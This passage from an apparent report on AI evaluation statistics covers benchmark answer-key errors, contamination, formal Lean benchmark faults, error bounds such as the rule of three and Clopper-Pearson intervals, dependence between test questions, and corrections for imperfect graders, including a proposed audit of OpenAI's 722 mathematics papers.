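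Zhai and colleagues ran the same models on the original and corrected versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on all the text questions and on only those whose statement or answer key they had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
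| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

After the corrections, most models gained 8 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. These gains imply that the team changed the statement or answer key of about a quarter of the questions. The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the overall ranking unchanged. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

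*From Small to Large* (2026) found much the same on medical questions. Removing 125 doubtful questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two or three points and left their order almost unchanged. Errors in the answer key seem to affect rankings only slightly, because they lower every model's score by a similar amount. But they do distort the error rate, which a certificate depends on.

In physics, wrong answer keys have made current models look much weaker than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine models' apparent failures on six benchmarks, and 63% of the error cases they audited were due to flaws in the benchmark. After corrections, the best models scored close to the maximum on leading tests. The experts dropped faulty questions from four of the benchmarks instead of repairing them, so part of the change may come from scoring the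 models on a different set of questions.

Such audits are becoming common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews in October 2026, an initiative to audit benchmarks and publish the findings.

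### Keys corrected with AI help

Auditors now rely heavily on AI models to find faulty questions, since people cannot recheck thousands of hard answers. The corrected key may therefore contain the models' mistakes. An auditor may replace a right answer with a wrong one that the models agree on. Perhaps more often, a wrong answer stays in the key because the models make the same mistake and so don't flag it. In both cases, models similar to the ones used in the audit will appear more reliable than they are.

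Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because their errors are not independent. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on questions about images. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% when answers were shuffled between questions.

Models that unanimously dispute an answer key have a mixed record. They were almost always right in the MMLU disputes that Yue and Vance settled, but MMLU consists mostly of textbook questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) looked at harder, graduate-level science questions. Of three checked by hand, only one had independent support for the view that the key was wrong. Looking for unanimous disputes would also have missed 51 of the 85 MMLU keys that experts had already corrected, according to EconoTimes.

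Hiding the models' answers from the reviewer can reduce the risk. In *From Small to Large*, the auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw only the question, the choices and the key. It had to choose its own answer before judging the key. The questions it audited included 60 chosen at random from those that all the tested models had solved. Hiding the answers prevents the auditor from simply siding with the majority, but it does not help when the auditor has the same gaps in knowledge as the tested models. The questions still await review by doctors.

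Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose repairs independently, used models for extra suggestions and checks, and left the final decisions to a third group of experts. Oddly, the corrected scores show that GPT-5.2 got 52% of the changed questions right, but the table implies it got only about 40% of the unchanged ones right. For Grok 4.1, the figures are 43% and 24%.

There may be an innocent explanation. HLE excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer, and an easy question with a wrong answer key would have passed that filter because the models' correct answers did not match the key. But the same pattern would appear if the experts had too often accepted the models' suggestions. The scores fit both explanations, but a new group of experts could distinguish them by solving a random sample of the changed questions without seeing any model's answer.

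### Public and private questions

A correct answer key is of little use if the test questions or their solutions were in the model's training data. This contamination raises the benchmark score without making the model any better at new problems, so the score no longer measures performance on the task population. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists contamination among the main weaknesses of current testing, along with developers' habit of reporting only some of their results.

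Contamination is a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom place a model that reproduces a published solution at one extreme, and a model that applies known techniques to a new problem, as mathematicians also do, closer to the other. It can be hard to tell where a given solution falls in this range.

The obvious defense is to keep the questions private, and only twelve FrontierMath problems are public. But OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. Besiroglu and colleagues state that the company has access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 randomly chosen solutions that were withheld. This access does not prove that OpenAI trained a model on the questions, but anyone certifying an OpenAI model would do better to use the 50 questions whose solutions were withheld. A much lower score on those than on the rest would be a warning sign.

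Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A LessWrong forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, pointed out that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author confirmed that the statement contained a nonsensical formula. Apparently nobody had reported the error before, even though anyone could read the problem. Outsiders had no chance of finding the errors in the private problems.

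Mathematicians can also write new problems for each test. In the First Proof project, they contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published. This avoids contamination and guarantees that a solution exists, but it is slow. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the second round needed thirty referees to judge 39 proofs submitted for ten problems, and testing each new system will take the same effort again.

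Open problems are safer still, since no complete solution exists for a model to memorize. But they have no answer key. Some benchmarks therefore ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Those programs can be faulty too. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems from its set of open problems because their checking programs might have rejected correct solutions. It also estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in the set have no solution of the required kind.

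### Formal benchmarks

A proof assistant removes the need for an answer key because its kernel checks each proof. But the formal statement of each problem, which people or AI models usually translate from prose, can be wrong just as an answer key can. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from an existing library and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* still warns that "errors may exist".

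*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks with programs that search for common faults. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The rest are warnings that somebody still has to examine.

Neither number is an error rate, because the audit covered thirteen versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and counted a fault again in each version that contained it. In one benchmark, ProverBench, the programs found 199 improper uses of axioms, which make up half of the 398 proven defects. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so if a benchmark file declares a theorem as an axiom, a model can "prove" the theorem by citing it.

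Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic, in which every operation must have a result. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A statement that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something else in Lean.

Some problems were mathematically wrong before anyone translated them. One ProverBench problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Its stated result is that every solution satisfies x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ for some n, where u = y − 2x. But x = 1, y = 4 is a solution with u = 2. This makes the left side 1 + 2√3, or about 4.46, which falls between the first power of 2 + √3 (3.73) and the second (13.93). The formula has x and u swapped. It should be u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which gives 2 + √3 for this solution.

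No sound prover can prove a false theorem, so a mistake that makes a theorem false lowers every score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements with proven defects by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals; one solved 3 of the repaired versions and the other solved 2. Other faults raise scores, because a formal version that leaves out part of what the problem asks for is easier to prove. One benchmark had many such omissions, and the provers did worse on a corrected version. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

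AI models can help find bad translations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only about one in four of its warnings was correct.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined the proofs that three teams had released for their AI provers. All 635 proofs from two of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, passed an audit of the kernel's verdicts, with no missing steps and no improper axioms. Eleven of these proofs relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, which a stricter standard would forbid.

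The same study compared formal statements with the prose problems, using a rough automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and found a mismatch in 15.2% of DeepSeek's items from one test set. This is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that human experts had found, but the program and the experts may have flagged different statements.

The files described as proofs for the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the benchmark's statements, with placeholders instead of proofs, so outsiders cannot use them to check the prover's reported score.

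## From test results to a bound on the error rate

A tester with a fair sample and a sound answer key still has to turn the number of errors into an error bound, which is the highest error rate compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. This takes a few lines of algebra for Quadrant, the hypothetical model that solved 300 pairs of equations without an error. The same algebra applies to the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 only if someone first checks a random sample of them.

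### No errors in n answers

Suppose a system gets each answer wrong with probability p, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of exactly k errors in n answers is then

P(k errors) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply this binomial model to programs such as flight controls, which receive about ten inputs a second.

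The questions need not be equally hard. If the tester draws each question at random from a large population and asks it once, p is the average chance of an error across that population.

The bound for a clean record follows in four steps:

1. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%.
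3. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
4. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. Taking logarithms in step 3 therefore gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the last result the rule of three. For Quadrant's 300 answers, it gives a bound of 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.994%. Tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times as many error-free answers, so a bound of one error in ten thousand takes about 30,000 and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion.

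The 95% is a property of the test, not the probability that Quadrant's error rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

Good systems also often fail the test. A system that errs once in 200 answers has half the error rate the certificate allows, but it has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. Even a system that errs once in 1,000 answers has only a 74% chance. A developer who wants to pass on the first attempt therefore needs a system whose error rate is many times lower than the bound being certified.

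### When the system makes some errors

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If the system makes k errors, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of k errors or fewer is exactly 5%. The bound has no simple formula when k is above zero, but statistical software computes it instantly. The table gives the resulting 95% bounds.

| Errors found | 100 answers | 300 answers | 30,000 answers |
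|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.021% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 0.035% |

One error in the 300 answers would have raised Quadrant's bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. A developer who expects an occasional error can plan a longer test, since at most one error in 473 answers, or at most two in 628, would also support a 1% bound.

The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose the tester plans to stop at 300 cases but sees one error and extends the test to 473, hoping to see no more. A system with a 1% error rate then has two chances to pass, and it passes about 7.5% of the time. The 95% confidence level on the certificate would therefore be too high.

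Researchers often report an interval with both a lower and an upper end, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If the system makes no errors in n tests, the upper end is then about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. A certificate needs only the upper end, because users don't need protection against a system being more reliable than the developer promised.

Many published margins of error come from a quicker method, which treats the error count as following a bell curve. For an observed error rate q, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). This works well for a model that gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. But with one error in 50 answers, it gives a range from −1.9% to 5.9%, while the exact two-sided interval goes from 0.05% to 10.6%. With no errors, q and the margin are both zero, so the formula puts the error rate at exactly zero even after a single correct answer.

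### Questions that are not independent

The binomial model also assumes that errors are independent, which fails more often in practice. Suppose a tester makes 300 arithmetic problems by changing the numbers in 30 templates, ten from each. If a system that can solve one problem from a template can solve all ten, the test provides only 30 independent pieces of evidence. A perfect score then supports a bound of 9.5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent problems would support.

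Real benchmarks have this problem to some degree. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combines several benchmarks. They found evidence of local dependence, meaning that a model's result on one question helps predict its result on another even after accounting for the model's general ability. They conclude that this undermines benchmarks as measuring instruments under current scoring methods. A tester who ignores the dependence will usually report a bound that is too low.

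Counting repeated runs on the same question as separate trials is a similar mistake. If a model always fails on 2% of questions and always succeeds on the rest, a tester could ask it 30 questions ten times each and count 300 trials. The model would have a 55% chance of a perfect record, because that only requires the 30 questions to include none that it fails. With 300 different questions, that chance would be about 0.2%.

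Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary, as long as the tester separates the randomness in which questions are drawn from the randomness in how the model answers each one.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from a NIST report on these two sources of chance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report compared ways of estimating both kinds of accuracy, using simulated data and the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic knowledge in several languages).

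An invented example shows why the two quantities need different margins of error. Two models each take a test of 200 questions and average 90%. The first model always solves 180 of the questions and never solves the other 20. The second has a 90% chance of solving each question. The usual formula gives both models a margin of about 4.2 percentage points.

That margin is far too wide for the first model's benchmark accuracy, which has no uncertainty because the model will score exactly 90% on this test every time. But its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 4 points, because a different 200 questions might include 12 that it cannot solve, or 28. Running the same questions again does not reduce this uncertainty. For the second model, running each question ten times cuts the margin for generalized accuracy to 1.3 points, because all of its variation is between runs.

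In general, with n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(nk),

where B is the variance between questions in the chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Variance is the square of the standard error, and the margin is 1.96 standard errors. Someone interested only in benchmark accuracy can drop the first term, because the questions are fixed. Someone writing a certificate has to keep it, and can shrink it only by adding questions.

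The results for real models were much the same. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the usual formula's intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, though more runs per question allowed narrower ones. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model in each of these pairs had done better on the benchmark's questions, but a buyer would have no firm reason to expect it to do better on new ones.

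Keller and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method for estimating generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the chance p that model i solves question j satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = aᵢ − dⱼ,

where aᵢ is the ability of the model and dⱼ is the difficulty of the question. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If ability equals difficulty, the odds are even. Each model's ability is a fixed number to estimate, while the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. Treating difficulty as random lets the tester draw conclusions about questions outside the test, because new questions should come from the same curve.

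Other researchers adapt the equation to their own data. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemini on 428 test items, with one random term for each item and another for each of nine subtests, because answers to the same item are not independent. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a random term for each scientific paper the models answered questions about. It found no strong evidence that four models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This does not show that the models are equally good, since a small test can miss a large difference.

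In the NIST study, the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower partly because the model relies on more assumptions, including one about the shape of the difficulty curve. The tester can check some of these assumptions against the data.

The method also estimates the difficulty of each question. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models. A tester who uses such labels to balance easy and hard questions may therefore not be balancing them for the models.

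NIST also measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, results for questions about small tables varied less from run to run than results for logic questions, but more from question to question. A tester with a limited budget would therefore do best to add new questions when testing on tables, and could use more of the budget for repeated runs when testing on logic.

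The mixed model has a practical weakness when a certificate needs a very low error bound. It estimates aᵢ from the pattern of a system's errors, and if the system made none, the best-fitting value is infinite. Keller and colleagues' method is therefore most useful for systems that make a fair number of mistakes. When there are no errors, the bound 3/n is simpler and safer.

Adding test questions tightens the bound on a model's error rate, but only for questions of the same kind, and users may ask different ones. *Validity*, a chapter in a book on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a model that passes 430 of 500 questions. That result supports an error bound of about 17% on questions drawn in the same way. Concluding that the model "has strong reasoning ability" is a much larger step, because that claim also covers other wordings, other kinds of task and real use.

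### How far testing can go

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. Some flight software must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 that a tester running ten copies of such a system day and night would wait an average of 114,155 years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

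The requirement is stricter than testing can support, but it is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a system that fails once in a billion hours. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that system would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

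Fixing faults as they are found and projecting the improvement forward, as engineers had hoped to do, still takes too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. Even at that rate of improvement, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years because it would hardly ever cause a failure.

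Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to expose the most troublesome faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterward without the repair causing a failure.

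They also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. They worked in hours of operation, but the argument is easier to follow with separate answers. Suppose that before the test every error rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The chance of n right answers in a row, averaged over all those rates, is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m right answers in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). So after n right answers, the chance that the next m are also right is

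(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After Quadrant gives 300 answers without an error, the chance that the next 300 will also be error-free is only about 50%, and the chance that the next 3,000 will be is about 9%.

This is compatible with 95% confidence in an error rate below 1%. Rates of 0.9% and 0.01% are both within that bound, but a system's chance of answering another 300 questions without an error is 7% at the first rate and 97% at the second. The test cannot distinguish these rates well, and the even odds are an average over all possible rates.

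When m is 1, the formula becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), which Littlewood and Strigini apply to a developer's track record. If all eight of a company's earlier products met their target, the ninth has a 90% chance of doing so. That is encouraging, but far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The estimate also depends on the ninth product resembling the first eight, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

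Treating all error rates as equally likely may be too pessimistic, since testers usually have some reason to expect a good system. One version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula allows for this by giving the observer an initial belief equivalent to b hours of failure-free operation. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, there are even odds of another b + t₀ hours without one. If b is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the test raises the total by 0.1%. Nearly all of the final confidence then comes from the initial belief, which needs its own justification.

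Another proposed solution was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gives the optimistic calculation: if three versions each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion. But experiments and theory both indicate that different programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. If the versions' failures are related, a tester has to measure how often they fail together, which is as infeasible as measuring the failure rate of one very reliable program.

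Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in ten thousand. Engineers have used such testing for a nuclear reactor's protection system. He adds that each input must be exactly as likely in the test as in real operation.

Language models are easier to test against this limit than flight software in one respect, because testers don't have to wait for questions to arrive. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that very low failure rates become measurable if a system receives few inputs in real use and a tester can run them much faster. At one cent per answer, 30,000 answers would cost $300 and three billion would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford.

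Grading is the harder part, as Butler and Finelli also pointed out. If a person needs one minute to judge each answer, 30,000 answers take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Three billion answers would take about 25,000 years at the same pace. So Rushby's figure is about right for AI systems too when people do the grading. Testers can go well beyond it when an ordinary program can check each answer, as with Quadrant's equations. For research papers that take a specialist weeks to read, even one error in a hundred is an ambitious bound.

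### Auditing OpenAI's mathematics papers

OpenAI's 722 papers are an example of the last kind. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems the papers address, and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after the release on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three failed because of one wrong sign. It invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 papers.

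It is tempting to divide these 17 papers by 722 and call the result, 2.4%, the model's error rate. But 17 is the number of papers with errors that somebody had found. If a share D of the papers were faulty, and readers had found a share r of those by 10 October, then

17 = 722 × D × r.

D would be 2.4% if readers had already found every faulty paper, but 24%, or 170 papers, if they had found only one in ten. The count fits both cases equally well. r may have been small, since hardly anyone had understood the proofs by then. But AI tools can also find mistakes, and many of the papers came with computer-checked proofs.

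The count also depends on which papers people chose to read. A paper that settles a famous conjecture attracts experts within hours, while a paper on a minor problem may go years without a careful reader. The 17 cases are therefore not a random sample of the errors. They may also differ in seriousness, but a repair counts the same whether it fixes a large gap in an argument or a small slip. The three withdrawals are not independent errors, since one wrong sign caused all of them.

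Littlewood and Strigini's problem of imperfect repairs applies to the 14 repaired papers, because each now has a new argument that fewer people have read than the old one.

A random audit would avoid most of these difficulties. It could work as follows:

1. The auditors fix the population. Here it is the 719 papers that remain after the withdrawals, in the versions that are online on a chosen date.
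2. They define an error as a main theorem that is false or that the written proof does not establish. A misprint does not count, but a gap does, even if it looks easy to repair.
3. They draw 100 papers with a public random number generator before anyone starts reading.
4. Two specialists read each paper separately. The auditors publish all 100 verdicts, and if the specialists cannot decide about a paper, it counts as an error.

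Counting undecided papers as errors is harsh, but letting auditors drop any paper that nobody could follow would be worse. The sample would then consist of the clearest papers, where mistakes are probably rarest.

If the auditors find no errors in a random sample of 100 papers, the rule of three gives a bound of 3%. They can do slightly better because the sample is a large part of the 719-paper collection. If 20 papers in the collection were faulty, the sample would miss all of them slightly less than 5% of the time, so the auditors could claim with 95% confidence that at most 19 papers, or 2.6%, are faulty. Like benchmark accuracy, this lower figure applies only to the collection. The bound is still 3% for further papers that the same model might write in the same way.

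Both figures assume that the specialists catch every error, and a tester would have to correct them if some errors slip past.

An audit of the original versions would be a fairer test of the model, because it would include the mistakes that people have since removed. If all 17 known cases count as errors, a sample of 100 would contain two or three on average, so the audit would probably find some. With two errors in the sample, the bound rises to 6.2%, more than twice the bound from an audit of the current versions that found no errors.

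The auditors would also need to allow for connections between papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI organized its results into 372 families. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers on theoretical computer science in 40 families. The simplest remedy is for the auditors to draw 100 families and have specialists read every paper in them. If the specialists found no errors, this would give a 3% bound on the share of families with any error, but they would have to read nearly 200 papers.

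They should also separate the papers with computer-checked proofs from the rest. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Verge, reports 300 main results with Lean proofs and 719 manuscripts, a ratio of about 42%. OpenAI warned that some of the other results "could have issues". A random sample of 100 papers would contain about 58 without a Lean proof, and finding no errors in those would support only a 5% bound on the error rate for such papers. A reader mainly interested in papers without Lean proofs would do better with a sample of 100 drawn only from them. For papers with Lean proofs, the specialists would mostly check that the theorem in Lean is the one in the paper.

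Any such result would apply only to papers that OpenAI chose to publish. The model also worked on more than 3,600 problems for which the company released nothing, and it may have produced many false proofs. If OpenAI filtered those out before publication, the audit would measure the reliability of the model and the filter together. Someone who used the model without the filter could see a much higher error rate.

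Tightening the bound would take a lot more reading. To claim with 95% confidence that no more than 7 of the 719 papers (just under 1%) are faulty, the auditors would have to check about 225 papers and find nothing wrong. To claim that none is faulty, they would have to check 684, because if exactly one paper were faulty, a smaller sample would have more than a 5% chance of missing it.

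## Fallible graders, repeated attempts and shared mistakes

The error bounds so far assume that the grader is always right. If it isn't, the measured error rate mixes the model's mistakes with the grader's. When the model is very reliable, the grader's mistakes can make up most of that rate.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader can accept a wrong answer or flag a right one. Let t be the share of wrong answers that it flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags. If the model's true error rate is e, the grader flags a share

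J = te + f(1 − e)

of all answers. Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (J − f)/(t − f).

Suppose a grader flags 95% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and it flags 3% of a model's answers overall. The true error rate is then (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 108 are wrong, and the grader flags 102 of those. It also flags 198 right answers, so two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

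The estimated error rate depends far more on f than on t. If the grader flags 1% of right answers, the model's error rate is 2.1%, and if it flags 3% of them, the model makes no errors. Lowering t from 95% to 85% raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.2%. Estimating f precisely takes a lot of human work. If people examine 500 right answers and find that the grader flagged ten, the 95% interval for f still runs from about 1% to 3.7%, so the model's error rate could be anything from zero to about 2%.

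The correction is simpler for graders who never raise a false alarm. Suppose specialists who catch 80% of faulty papers audit 100 of OpenAI's papers and find nothing wrong. The upper bound on the share of faulty papers is then roughly 3% divided by 0.8, or about 3.7%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a certification test:

1. People mark a small random sample of answers as right or wrong. The grader marks the same answers, and the comparison gives estimates of t and f.
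2. The tester chooses the highest acceptable error rate, a, and works out the share of answers that the grader would flag if the model had exactly that rate: L = f + (t − f)a.
3. The tester subtracts a safety margin from L.
4. The grader alone marks a much larger sample. The model passes if the share of flagged answers is below the reduced limit.

For 95% confidence, the margin is

1.645 × √( L(1 − L)/N + a²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

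where N is the size of the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people found in the small one. The first term allows for chance in the large sample, and the other two for uncertainty about t and f. Feng and colleagues prove that a model with an unacceptable error rate passes at most about 5% of the time. The proof relies on bell-curve approximations, though, and they warn that these may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

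Adding a grader's verdicts to human ones doesn't always help. Suppose people mark 2,000 answers and find 20 wrong, and the grader from the earlier example then marks another 10,000 and flags 3%. The lowest error rate this test can certify is about 1.7%. The 2,000 human verdicts alone can certify about 1.45%, so the tester would have done better to ignore the grader. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when the grader improves on human verdicts alone. At low error rates, the grader's false-alarm rate must be roughly smaller than the model's error rate. If a model errs once in a thousand answers, its grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than one right answer in a thousand.

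Their own experiments were less demanding. In a simulation, they certified failure rates below 25% using 100 human verdicts and 10,000 from a grader. Their real data concerned toxic or unsafe text. With a good grader, the test was much better at passing models that deserved to pass than a test using human verdicts alone. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did even better. It also combines a few human verdicts with many automatic ones, but doesn't estimate t and f separately.

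### Faults of the dataset, the model and the grader

The correction works only if t and f are the same for the large sample as for the answers that people marked. A tester who takes them from a study of another model, or of easier questions, can get a badly wrong result. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, show this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. They treat every benchmark result as depending jointly on the dataset, the model and the grader.

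First, a mathematician read all the problems in the dataset twice, and the team edited 647 of them. The team also set aside 247 that no grader could score by comparing a final answer with a key, for example because they lacked a figure or asked for a proof or an estimate. One asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but includes no figure. When GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the drawing, the benchmark's own grader, a language model called Omni-Judge, marked the reply incorrect. On another problem, GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the competition's rules, and Omni-Judge marked that incorrect too.

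Faults can also raise a score. One problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a certain competition. Nobody could work this out without the question sheets, but GPT-5 answered correctly and received credit. It may have seen the competition's problems during training.

Ballon and colleagues then had five models answer the remaining 4,181 problems and scored the answers with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. The choice of grader changed the ranking, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only with GPT-5 mini. On the hardest problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points lower with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 4 points higher. No single pair of values for t and f can correct both models' scores, so a tester has to estimate t and f from the answers of the model being certified.

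The two graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. The dataset was at fault in 14. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the others, mostly because it did not recognize that two expressions were equal. In one case, the answer key gave the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's simpler form, n(n + 1)/3 rounded up, although the two are equal for every n.

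A better grader can also do worse when the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only four pairs, such as (2, 1) and (3, 1), but (9, 2) also works, since 85 is five times 17. GPT-5 correctly answered that the solutions are all pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the key as correct, marked this answer wrong, while Omni-Judge, the weaker grader, accepted it.

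The mathematicians looked only at disagreements, so the 96.4% is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. Estimating t and f requires a random sample of all the answers, including those on which the graders agree.

### Grading the steps of an argument

A right final answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning, since a pupil can strike the sixes out of 16/64 and still get the correct 1/4. A grader that checks the reasoning has to judge every step, and an early mistake makes the later steps harder to judge. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model copies the fraction as 3/5, derives 5x = 9x − 20 (which should be 9x − 21 even with the wrong fraction), and concludes that x = 5, when the correct answer is 14. The last step follows correctly from the one before, so a grader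 reading the whole solution may accept it.

Their method, ARES, judges each step only on premises that it has already accepted. It goes through the argument many times. At each step, a language model estimates the probability that the step follows from the premises kept so far. The program keeps the step as a new premise with that probability and otherwise discards it. A step's score is its average estimate over all the runs. If the miscopied fraction gets an estimate of 5%, the program discards it in about 95% of runs. The next step has no support in those runs, so it and the conclusion also get low scores.

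You et al. prove that with at least ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the scores of all m steps are within ε of their true averages with probability at least 1 − δ. For a ten-step argument, 300 runs are enough to put every score within 0.1 of its true average with 95% confidence. But the guarantee covers only the randomness of the runs. If the language model wrongly classifies a step as valid, more runs will only estimate the wrong score more precisely.

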